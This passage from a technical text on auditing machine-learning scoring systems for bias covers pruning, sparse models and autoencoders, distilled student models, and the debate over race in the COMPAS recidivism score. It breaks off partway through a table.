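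Small changes like this add up across a large network, so engineers retrain what is left. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) train the network, delete every weight below a threshold, and train the surviving weights again from their current values. They tested this on AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights. Without retraining, accuracy began to drop when about a third of the connections were left, but retraining maintained it until about a tenth were left. Repeating the deletion and retraining several times worked better than one large cut, and reduced AlexNet to 6.7 million weights with no loss of accuracy.

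In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) reset the surviving weights after each round of pruning to the random values they had before any training, then retrained the smaller network. They typically removed 20% of the remaining weights per round, which leaves 0.8ⁿ of the original weights after *n* rounds, so it takes 11 rounds to remove more than 90%. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a version with 3.6% of the weights was as accurate as the original. When they instead gave the surviving connections new random starting values, accuracy fell below the original's with 21% of the weights remaining. They concluded that a large network contains a small one that happened to start with good values, like a winning lottery ticket. Later work, recounted in *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), found that larger networks need to be reset to values from early in training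 instead.

Retraining is a problem for an audit because it changes the network. The lottery ticket procedure produces a network that is about as accurate as the original but may have learned different patterns. Han and colleagues' version stays closer to the original because it keeps the trained weights. With either procedure, as with distillation, an auditor should train the new network on the original's scores instead of real outcomes, then measure fidelity.

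### Why a pruned network can stay unreadable

Pruning removes an input from a network only when it cuts every route from that input to the output, so the 50-input network described earlier could still use all its inputs after heavy pruning. If an engineer deletes 90% of the weights evenly across each layer, postcode still feeds 100 units in the first layer. Each of those feeds about 100 units in the second layer, and a tenth of these still connect to the output. That leaves about 100 × 100 × 0.1 = 1,000 of the original million routes from postcode to the output.

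In practice, pruning doesn't remove connections evenly across inputs. Han and colleagues pruned a digit classifier that connects 784 pixels to 300 first-layer units, and kept 8% of those 235,200 weights, an average of about 24 per pixel. Pixels near the edge of the image lost the most connections, because people write digits in the middle. So magnitude pruning tends to disconnect useless inputs. But postcode helps to predict repayment, so it would probably keep more of its connections, as the central pixels did.

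Deleting whole units doesn't solve this either. If the engineer removes half the units in each layer, every remaining first-layer unit still receives all 50 inputs.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that the units that remain after pruning are no easier to understand. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) counted how many of 2,048 units in ResNet-50 responded to a recognisable concept, such as a colour or an object. A unit counted if the part of the image that activated it overlapped by as little as 5% with the part people had labelled as showing the concept. The count never rose, and it stayed about the same until only 10% to 17% of the weights remained, when it fell along with accuracy. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) used a different measure of readability and also found no significant relationship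 with the amount of pruning (correlation 0.092).

Frankle and Bau also checked whether units still responded to the same concepts after pruning. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally readable units were still readable, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept, so only a little over half of the original labels still applied. Frankle and Bau used lottery ticket retraining, which leaves a network free to learn new concepts, so a method that changes the network less might preserve more labels. Even so, an auditor who labels a unit in a pruned network can't assume that the label fits the same unit in the original.

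### Selecting inputs

If the aim is to find out which inputs matter, it makes sense to penalise inputs instead of individual weights. A group penalty treats all the first-layer weights from one input as a unit. With *W*ⱼ for the list of weights leaving input *j*, training minimises

$$L(W)+\lambda\sum_{j}\|W_j\|_2,$$

where *L* is the prediction error and ‖*W*ⱼ‖₂ is the length of the list, the square root of the sum of its squares. Suppose that an input has two weights, 0.3 and 0.4, with length 0.5. A penalty that shortens the list by 0.2 scales both weights down to 0.18 and 0.24. A penalty that shortens it by 0.5 or more sets both to zero, and the input is gone. An L1 penalty that shrank each weight separately by 0.35 would remove the first and leave 0.05 of the second, so the input would stay.

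Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, extend this idea. They add a direct connection from each input to the output, so that the prediction is a weighted sum θᵀ*x* plus the output of an ordinary network. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta,W}\ L(\theta,W)+\lambda\|\theta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|W_j\|_\infty\le M|\theta_j|\ \text{ for every input } j.$$

The left-hand side of the constraint is the largest weight, ignoring sign, from input *j* into the first hidden layer. If *M* is 10 and the direct weight on sex is 0.02, no hidden weight on sex can exceed 0.2. If the direct weight is zero, all the hidden weights on sex must be zero, so changing an applicant's sex cannot change the prediction. LassoNet becomes the sparse linear model described earlier when *M* = 0, because the hidden layers get no inputs, and an ordinary network when *M* is very large.

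Tying everything to a linear term looks risky for an input like sex in the earlier example, which raises scores in one type of postcode and lowers them equally in the other. Its linear effect is zero. Whether LassoNet keeps it depends on *M*. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm adjusts the weights to satisfy the constraint. For an input with one hidden weight, if the training step produced a direct weight of *v* and a hidden weight of *u*, the adjustment solves

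$$\min_{b,w}\ \tfrac12(v-b)^2+\tfrac12(u-w)^2+\lambda|b|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |w|\le M|b|.$$

If *v* = 0, *u* = 1 and the penalty is 1, then with *M* = 10 the best values are *b* = (10 − 1)/(1 + 10²) ≈ 0.09 and *w* ≈ 0.89. LassoNet gives the input a small direct weight that it didn't need, to keep most of its hidden weight. With *M* = 1, the same formula gives *b* = (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and LassoNet drops the input. An auditor who suspects that an attribute matters only in combination with others should therefore set *M* high. Lemhadri and colleagues use 10 by default.

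LassoNet starts with a fully trained network and raises λ a little at a time, retraining briefly at each level, until no inputs are left. This produces a series of networks with roughly the computation needed to train one, and an auditor can see when sex is dropped as an input and how much fidelity is lost with it. In one test, Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to a housing dataset with 13 real inputs. The network with the lowest test error used 12 real inputs and one noise column. LassoNet doesn't provide significance tests, so nothing flagged that column as noise. On smartphone sensor data, 50 of 561 inputs were enough to identify people's activities 84.9% of the time, compared with 85.3% using all of them. On recordings of spoken letters, though, cutting 617 inputs to 50 reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 88.5%.

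Another method puts a gate in front of each input. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) multiplies input *j* by

$$z_j=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mu_j+\varepsilon_j)\big),$$

where μⱼ is learned and εⱼ is fresh random noise with standard deviation σ. A gate at 0 blocks the input and a gate at 1 lets it through. Training minimises the average prediction error plus λ times the expected number of open gates, which is

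$$\sum_j \Phi(\mu_j/\sigma),$$

with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If μⱼ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the gate is at least partly open 84% of the time, and at μⱼ = −0.5 it is open 16% of the time. The noise occasionally reopens a gate that closed early in training, so a useful input gets another chance. After training, the noise is switched off and any gate with μⱼ at or below zero stays shut. Unlike an L1 penalty, the gate penalty doesn't depend on the size of the network's weights, so it doesn't shrink the effects of the inputs it keeps.

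*GRAFT* (2026), a model of survival times, still uses this method. It applies the same gates to every person in a training batch to select inputs for the population as a whole. That suits a general audit, but the gate for an attribute that affects only a few people may close.

Both methods normally learn from real outcomes, which can mislead an auditor about what an existing network relies on. On data about breast cancer survival, a gated network used two of 221 variables and ranked patients slightly better than a standard network that had all 221 (0.633 against 0.612, where 0.5 is chance). The two variables are evidently good predictors, but they reveal little about what the standard network relied on. The auditor has to fit the gated network to the existing network's scores instead. Correlated inputs can also mislead. The gates paper notes that if two inputs are copies of each other, there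 is no right answer about which to keep. A protected attribute could therefore be missing from the selected inputs only because a close proxy took its place.

### Sparse final layers

Selecting inputs doesn't help much when the input is text or an image, because no single word or pixel stands for religion or race. Most networks end with a linear layer, however, which adds up the internal features computed by the earlier layers. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the earlier layers as they are and replace only this last one with a sparse version. With *h* for a case's internal features and β for their weights, they minimise

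$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^{\top}\beta+\beta_0-y_i)^2+\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\Big],$$

or the equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes. The L1 part removes features, and the squared part spreads weight among correlated features so that the choice between them is less arbitrary.

The sparse layers lose little accuracy. For a classifier that sorts images into 1,000 categories, Wong and colleagues needed only 20 to 30 of 2,048 features per category. They also showed that the features with the largest weights in an ordinary, dense layer can be a poor summary of the model. A classifier of toxic comments was 83.3% accurate with its dense layer, but only 55.4% accurate when they kept just the five features with the largest weights. With a sparse layer, it was 82.5% accurate, and 82.3% accurate with just the top five.

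People also found the sparse layers easier to follow. Wong and colleagues showed online workers pictures of five features that a model used to recognise an unnamed category, then asked which of three images the model would match best to that category. Workers chose correctly 63% of the time for sparse layers and 36% for dense ones, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

Wong and colleagues then audited two toxicity classifiers built on BERT, a network that turns text into internal features. Earlier researchers had found that Toxic-BERT treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, and had trained Debiased-BERT to avoid this. For each feature in the sparse layer, Wong and colleagues made a word cloud of the words that activated it most. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that indicated toxicity.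 Debiased-BERT still depended on such words, but in the opposite direction. They no longer counted towards toxicity, and made up 43% of the clouds for features that counted against it.

To follow up on this finding, Wong and colleagues took toxic comments that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. The sparse version then labelled 74.4% of them non-toxic. The original Debiased-BERT, with its dense layer, labelled 62.2% of the same altered comments non-toxic. The second result matters more because the original is the model people might deploy.

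The 62.2% is an upper limit on how many labels the extra word changed, because Wong and colleagues chose comments that the sparse version had labelled toxic, and the original may already have judged some of them non-toxic before the word was added. In the examples they print, the sparse version's scores moved only from about 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, just across the threshold of 0.5. Adding a neutral word to the same comments would show how much of the change comes from the mention of a religion. The test also doesn't show that the classifier treats Christian writers differently, because the group a comment mentions may not be the writer's own.

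The sparse layer makes only the final step readable. The dense layers below it still compute each feature from the whole comment, and the word clouds show only roughly what each feature responds to.

### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made networks sparse during training, rather than pruning weights from a network that had learned to use all of them. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The models have many more units than usual, but each unit has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding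 neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest set of parts that can do the task when every other part is frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it, and its circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Near the input, one unit detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

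Gao and colleagues tested their interpretation of a circuit that counts nested brackets. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day. A lender is therefore unlikely to replace its model with a sparse one. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activations. When they altered the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model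 became much more likely to produce the other mark. They tried this on two tasks in a four-layer model and call the results preliminary.

A replication by Drori (2026), *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, used tasks closer to a protected attribute. In one, the model should follow a male or female name with "he" or "she". Drori also found smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones, typically about 10 parts for this task. But the same pruning method found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, in which the model should follow male names with "is" and female names with "when". The method can evidently build a working circuit for a task the model never learned.

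In another task, the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability because they relied on the second name. An auditor who read such a circuit would get a clear but false account of how the model uses gender. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

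Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task at all. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule describing those places. Then they restore the weight only where the rule applies and calculate

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{loss with the weight restored by the rule}-\text{normal loss}}{\text{loss without the weight}-\text{normal loss}}.$$

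Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, recovery is 0.8. To pass, a rule must recover at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 0.25. On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models passed reliably, as did 9.6% from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% from two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still lack a short explanation.

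The models are also small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a five-layer model trained on simple stories, reports features for grammar and characters' states but none for world knowledge. A model that uses a surname as a proxy for ethnicity relies on world knowledge.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network alone and describes its activations in different terms. Networks can store more patterns than they have units by spreading each pattern over many units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites a layer's activations *h* as

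$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i.$$

Each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction, a particular combination of units, and *f*ᵢ(*h*) measures how strongly that feature is present, with zero meaning that it is absent. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h),$$

which rewards an accurate reconstruction from few active features. A layer of 1,000 units might get an autoencoder with 16,000 features, of which 30 are active for a given applicant. A person then looks at the applicants who activate a feature most and tries to name it, perhaps "has moved house often".

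The autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and some of the network's dependence on race could lie in the part it misses. Gao and colleagues also object that circuits built from such features may partly reflect how researchers chose to describe the network. An autoencoder may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that one kind of unit in language models gives descriptions as sparse as an autoencoder's.

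A feature that tracks sex shows that the network represents sex, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues point out in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) that a unit can carry a lot of information about a protected attribute and still have no effect if its outgoing weights are all zero. In their experiments, however, pruning the connections that carried more of this information generally reduced bias more. To show that the network uses sex, the auditor has to change the feature's value and see whether the prediction changes.

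### What each method can show about a protected attribute

| Method | What is sparse | What the auditor reads | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Weights | A retrained version of the network | Very little, since most useful inputs stay connected |
| LassoNet and stochastic gates | Inputs | A new or heavily retrained network | Whether the network's scores can be matched without the attribute |
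| Sparse final layer | Internal features | The original features with a new last layer | Which features related to the attribute raise or lower the prediction |
| Weight-sparse training | Weights | A network built to be sparse | The steps from the attribute to the output, on narrow tasks |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal features | The original network, described differently | Whether the network represents the attribute |

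For a credit model with 50 named inputs, selecting inputs is the most practical choice. If race is one of the inputs and a gated network can closely match the model's scores only when race is included, that is good evidence that the model depends directly on race. If race isn't an input, the method can only list possible proxies, and the auditor has to check separately how well each one predicts race.

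Checking inputs one at a time can miss a proxy that the network builds by combining several of them. For example, a single internal feature that combines postcode, first name and type of employer might match race closely. Methods that make features sparse are better suited to finding such proxies. They also suit text, where Wong and colleagues found that a model with no input for religion still depended on it.

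## What have distilled models shown about real scoring systems?

Outsiders who audit a real scoring system rarely get its weights, and often they can't run it on their own cases. Sometimes they can get records of past cases with each person's score, some of the inputs, and what the person later did. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for auditors in this position and tests it on two scores from policing, one from a lender and one from the courts. The court score, COMPAS, was already the subject of a public argument about race. Several groups have fitted readable models to it, and they disagree about what those models show.

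### Comparing a score with real outcomes

A student can show that a score rises with some input, but not whether it should. Tan and colleagues therefore fit two GAMs to the same cases, using the same inputs. The first is an ordinary student, which imitates the score. The second, the outcome model, predicts what really happened, for example whether a borrower defaulted. Both models add up one curve for each input, so an auditor can subtract one model from the other, curve by curve. If *s*ᵢ is the student's curve for input *i* and *o*ᵢ is the outcome model's, the difference at a value *x*ᵢ is

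$$d_i(x_i)=s_i(x_i)-o_i(x_i).$$

A positive difference for women would mean the score rates women as riskier than their recorded outcomes justify, given the other inputs. Two decision trees would be much harder to compare, since they may split on different variables in a different order.

Subtracting the curves makes sense only if both models use the same scale. The outcome model works in logits, but an organisation can report its score on any scale. The Chicago police's score, for example, runs from 0 to 500. The risk it is meant to predict, involvement in a shooting, barely changes with the score below 350 and then climbs steeply. Tan and colleagues assume that risk never falls as the score rises, and convert each score to roughly the logit of the outcome rate among people with similar scores. If 10% of people who score about 400 are later involved in a shooting, a score of 400 becomes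 ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. They then train the student to predict the converted scores. The Chicago and lending scores needed this calibration step, while the other two were already aligned with outcomes.

Calibration can hide a penalty on one group. If outcomes hardly vary below a score of 350, the converted scores hardly vary there either, and the student would barely reflect a 50-point penalty in that range. Police officers would still see the penalty in the original score, so an auditor should also fit a student to the unconverted scores.

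Some differences between the curves arise by chance. To estimate how large these could be, Tan and colleagues refit both models on many overlapping subsamples and measure how much the curves move. The 95% confidence interval for a difference is

$$d_i\pm1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_i)+\mathrm{Var}(o_i)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,o_i)}.$$

Fitting both models to the same subsamples lets an auditor estimate the covariance between their errors. Suppose the curves differ by 0.20 at some age, and each has a standard error of 0.08. If their errors are unrelated, the interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.42 and includes zero. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because an unusual subsample pushes both curves the same way, the interval narrows to between 0.04 and 0.36. Each interval applies to only one age, so an auditor who checks 50 ages may find two or three differences that are just noise.

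Tan and colleagues give both models every available input, including race and sex, even when the score's owner leaves them out. They suggest that a flat race curve in the student is evidence against racial bias as well as against direct use of race. The conclusion about bias is too strong when the other inputs include proxies for race, because a proxy can account for the whole gap, as postcode did in the earlier lending example.

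### Testing for missing inputs

The file may also lack inputs that the score uses. Tan and colleagues test for this by comparing the two models' mistakes. For each case, they measure how far the student is from the real score *S* and how far the outcome model is from the real outcome *O*, then calculate

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(|\hat S-S|,\ |\hat O-O|\big).$$

Suppose a lender looks at savings, but the auditor's file doesn't include them. The student will overestimate the risk score of applicants with large savings, and the outcome model will overestimate their chance of default. Both models make large errors on the same people, so their errors are positively correlated. If the file includes everything important, the correlation should be near zero.

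The test can detect a missing input only if the input both affects the score and predicts the outcome. It would therefore miss a lender's penalty for something unrelated to repayment, even though this is the kind of arbitrary penalty an auditor is looking for. The test can also give a positive result when no input is missing, because the student and the outcome model are the same kind of model and may both miss the same interaction between inputs in the file.

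### Checks where the answer was known

Tan and colleagues could check the student model against the truth for two of the four scores. Goel and colleagues had proposed the first, a simple score for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues used it to score 126,457 stops from 2012, then gave the student those scores and 40 inputs. The student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other input a weight of zero.

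The second check used the Chicago police's score and arrest data from 2012 to 2016. The released data had 16 inputs, but the police said that the score used only eight of them, and stressed that these did not include race or sex. The student's curves were flat only for the eight unused inputs. Those inputs did affect the outcome model's predictions, so an auditor who had fitted only that model could have wrongly concluded that the police score used race.

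These checks were fairly easy. The stop-and-frisk score is a sum of three terms, and even a linear student copied it perfectly. A linear student also imitated the Chicago score almost as well as a GAM did, with a typical error of 17.4 points compared with 17.2 for the GAM. In both cases the data included all the important inputs, so race did not have to stand in for a missing one. The results show that the method works on simple scoring formulas with complete data, but a network with a million weights is much more complex.

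| Score | Scale | GAM student's typical error | Random forest's typical error | Correlation between the two models' errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 2.60 | 2.48 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 0.10 to 0.13 |

Nobody outside the online lender Lending Club knew how it rated loans. Tan and colleagues compared a student model of its ratings with an outcome model of actual defaults, using loans from 2007 to 2011 and this time allowing terms for pairs of inputs. Both models associated a mortgage with more risk for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime housing crisis, than for later loans, but the effect was much smaller in the student. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its ratings cautiously, with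 a delay. As this finding illustrates, the method has the advantage that the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which inputs to investigate.

Known-answer tests have also been done on actual neural networks, but they bear less directly on discrimination. In the separate paper on GAM students described earlier, Tan and colleagues altered bicycle-hire records by adding 1 to the number of hires whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then trained a new network on the altered records. The student's humidity curve showed the added bump. They also picked input values where the student's curves departed from a known formula and found that the network made larger errors there, as it should if the curves describe the network.

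The GAM students copied the large network less accurately when inputs interacted. When the formula had three interaction terms, the students' typical error in copying the network was 0.35, larger than the network's own typical error of 0.21 in approximating the formula.

None of these tests built a known dependence on a protected attribute into a network and checked whether the student found it. The test models in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) are a suitable starting point. They include neural networks whose output is a sum of separate contributions, so a researcher can compare each true contribution with the explanation. An auditor could train such a network with race as an input, add realistic proxies, and check whether a student assigns the right contribution to race and to each proxy.

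### Race and the COMPAS score

Courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), developed by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gives separate scores for reoffending in general and for violent crime, each from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counting as low risk. Race is not an input, but the scores draw on a questionnaire that includes questions about work and money.

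The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, and matched those scored before trial with their criminal records. According to the counts in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS rated 2,174 of 3,696 Black defendants as medium or high risk (59%), compared with 854 of 2,454 white defendants (35%). Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the figures were 45% and 23%. In the terms used earlier, the first gap is statistical dependence on race, and the second violates equalised odds. The dispute is about where the difference comes from.

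To find out, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants. It was, in effect, a small linear student trained on hard labels, where 1 means that COMPAS rated the defendant medium or high risk. The main terms were

$$\text{logit}(p)=-1.526+0.477\,\text{Black}+1.308\,\text{under 25}-1.356\,\text{over 45}+0.269\,\text{priors}+\dots$$

The remaining terms covered sex, other races, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. Reoffending came after the COMPAS score, so it could not have affected it. ProPublica included it to compare people with the same outcome.

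ProPublica interpreted the race coefficient to mean that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. That figure applies to men aged 25 to 45 who face a felony charge, have no prior offences and don't reoffend. The formula gives these men a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score if they are white and 25.9% if they are Black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, so a Black man's chance is only 26% higher. For the violent score, the race coefficient was larger, at 0.659, and ProPublica put the difference at 77%.

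Tan and colleagues' student model also had a race curve that was higher for African Americans than for white defendants. The gap was wider than in the outcome model, so COMPAS appeared to overstate the risk of African Americans and understate that of white defendants, relative to their recorded outcomes. The effect of prior offences was very similar in the two models, but the effect of sex differed, with women's predicted risk higher in the student model than their outcomes justified. In ProPublica's regression, women likewise had higher general scores than comparable men, but lower violent scores.

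Tan and colleagues point out that outcomes are an imperfect standard because past discrimination can affect who gets arrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica made an important mistake in preparing its files on reoffending within two years. The mistake affects an outcome model fitted to those files but not a student fitted to the scores, so the student's race curve is more reliable than the comparison with outcomes.

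But the student was not a good copy of COMPAS. If all ten scores were equally common, guessing the average for everyone would give a typical error of 2.87 points. The student's error was 2.01, so it would explain only about half of the variance in the scores. A random forest did no better, which suggests that the problem was not the simplicity of the GAM. More data hardly helped either, since adding about 3,000 people only reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and fitting the student to only 1,000 people raised it to just 2.1. Together with the positive correlation in the missing-input test, these results are good evidence that COMPAS uses something important that ProPublica's file lacks.

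### The objection about age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica mistook an effect of age for an effect of race. COMPAS turns a raw score into the score from 1 to 10. According to the company's guide for practitioners, the raw score for violent crime is a weighted sum:

$$-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,\text{violence}+w_4\,\text{work and education}+w_5\,\text{noncompliance}.$$

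The last three terms summarise answers to the questionnaire, and the general score has a similar form. Rudin and colleagues reason that these answers can only raise the score. At any age, the lowest scores should therefore belong to people who were first arrested at that age and have nothing else counting against them, and those scores show the age term by itself.

If the guide were right, a plot of raw scores against age would have a straight lower edge, but the edge was bent. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. This reconstruction assumes that at nearly every age the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every part of the questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history but not for work or drug use.

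ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated everyone in a band as the same age. But the reconstructed age term falls by about 0.9 across the middle band. If all the Black defendants in that band were 31 and all the white defendants 35, the age term alone would put their raw scores 0.2 apart, and the difference would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

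Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age term from the general score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race lowered the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and from 0.573 to 0.562 with a linear model. Since they could always find a model without race that was almost as accurate, they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

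Their criticism of the age bands is convincing, but a small change in error does not show that the effect of race is small. Suppose a score adds one point for people who have trouble finding work, and that this applies to 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants, in groups of equal size. If an auditor can't see the answers about work and leaves out race, the auditor's model can only predict the average, 0.5, for everyone, with a typical error of 0.5. With race, the model predicts 0.6 for Black defendants and 0.4 for white defendants, but the typical error falls only to 0.49. Yet the question about work raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 0.2 points more than white defendants' scores.

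The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what Rudin and colleagues' figures allow. With two equal groups and a constant difference *g* between them, adding race reduces the mean squared error by *g*²/4, provided that the other inputs don't predict race. Then

$$g=2\sqrt{0.521^2-0.506^2}\approx0.25.$$

A difference of 0.25 is about as much as the reconstructed age term changes over four and a half years for a defendant in his twenties. If the other inputs partly predict race, the same fall in error implies a larger difference. The figures are therefore compatible with a noticeable racial difference among people of the same age and recorded history. They are not enough to tell whether that difference comes from questionnaire answers the researchers lacked or from poorly measured criminal records.

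### The range of models that fit

A model with race and a model without it can imitate COMPAS almost equally well, so an auditor who fits only one of them gets a somewhat arbitrary answer. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose looking at every well-fitting model at once. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. For a class of models *F*, a reference model *f*ᵣ and a tolerance ε, the set is

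$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F:\ \text{loss}(f)\le\text{loss}(f_r)+\varepsilon\}.$$

When an auditor uses the idea on students, the loss measures how far each student is from the score it imitates. Fisher and colleagues then measure how much each model relies on an input by scrambling it, which means giving each person the value of another person chosen at random:

$$\text{reliance}(f)=\frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with the input scrambled}}{\text{ordinary loss of } f}.$$

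A value of 1 means that scrambling does not change the loss, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value among the models in the Rashomon set.

A small example shows why the range can be wide. Suppose a score equals some quantity with variance 1, plus noise with variance 0.5, and that the inputs *X*₁ and *X*₂ are both exact copies of the quantity. Any student of the form *bX*₁ + (1 − *b*)*X*₂, with *b* between 0 and 1, makes the same predictions and has a mean squared error of 0.5. Scrambling *X*₁ adds 2*b*² to the error, so reliance on *X*₁ is

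$$\frac{0.5+2b^2}{0.5}=1+4b^2.$$

Reliance on *X*₁ is 1 for a student that ignores it, 2 for one that uses both copies equally and 5 for one that uses only *X*₁. The model class reliance is therefore 1 to 5. No amount of audit data can narrow this range, because the two inputs never differ. Race and a close proxy can cause a milder form of the same problem. Fisher and colleagues also define a version that scrambles an input only among people who are similar on the other inputs, which isolates what that input adds. This version is harder to estimate because close matches may be rare.

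The researchers applied the main version to the COMPAS violent recidivism scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants. They used a flexible class of models that predict defendants' scores from their similarity to other defendants. They fitted a reference model to 500 of the defendants, set the tolerance at 10% of its cross-validated error, and used the remaining 2,873 to measure reliance.

| Inputs scrambled together | Reference model | Lowest to highest in the set | 95% interval for the range |
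|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The lower limit of 1.00 means that some model in the set fits well without using race or sex. The upper limit means that scrambling both raises the squared error of any well-fitting model by at most 56%. Scrambling age and criminal history raises the error by at least 77%, so they matter more than race and sex in every well-fitting model. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one. Because they scrambled race and sex together, they give no separate figure for race.

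COMPAS uses inputs that Fisher and colleagues' models lack, so to apply this range to COMPAS, they assume that at least one model in the Rashomon set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unmeasured proxies. Nobody can check this assumption from the file. In simulations where they knew the true reliance, their intervals covered it as often as intended when the model class was moderately wrong, but too rarely when it was badly wrong. The intervals were two to four times as wide as those from a standard method.

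Searching the whole Rashomon set is feasible only for some kinds of models. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and similarity-based models, but describe the calculation for a class of neural networks as an open problem. An auditor can still use this method to study a network, because only the student models have to belong to a searchable class. It may be possible to list every model in the set when the models are small and made of rules. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) reports a set of 2,003 rule-based models on the COMPAS data and counts how often each input appears in them. A sample of 400 models gave almost the same frequencies as the full set.

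### What the missing answers leave open

The full COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of them concern a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues counted the items used in each part of the two risk scores and how many of those items they could obtain.

| Part of the questionnaire | Score that uses it | Items available |
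|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |
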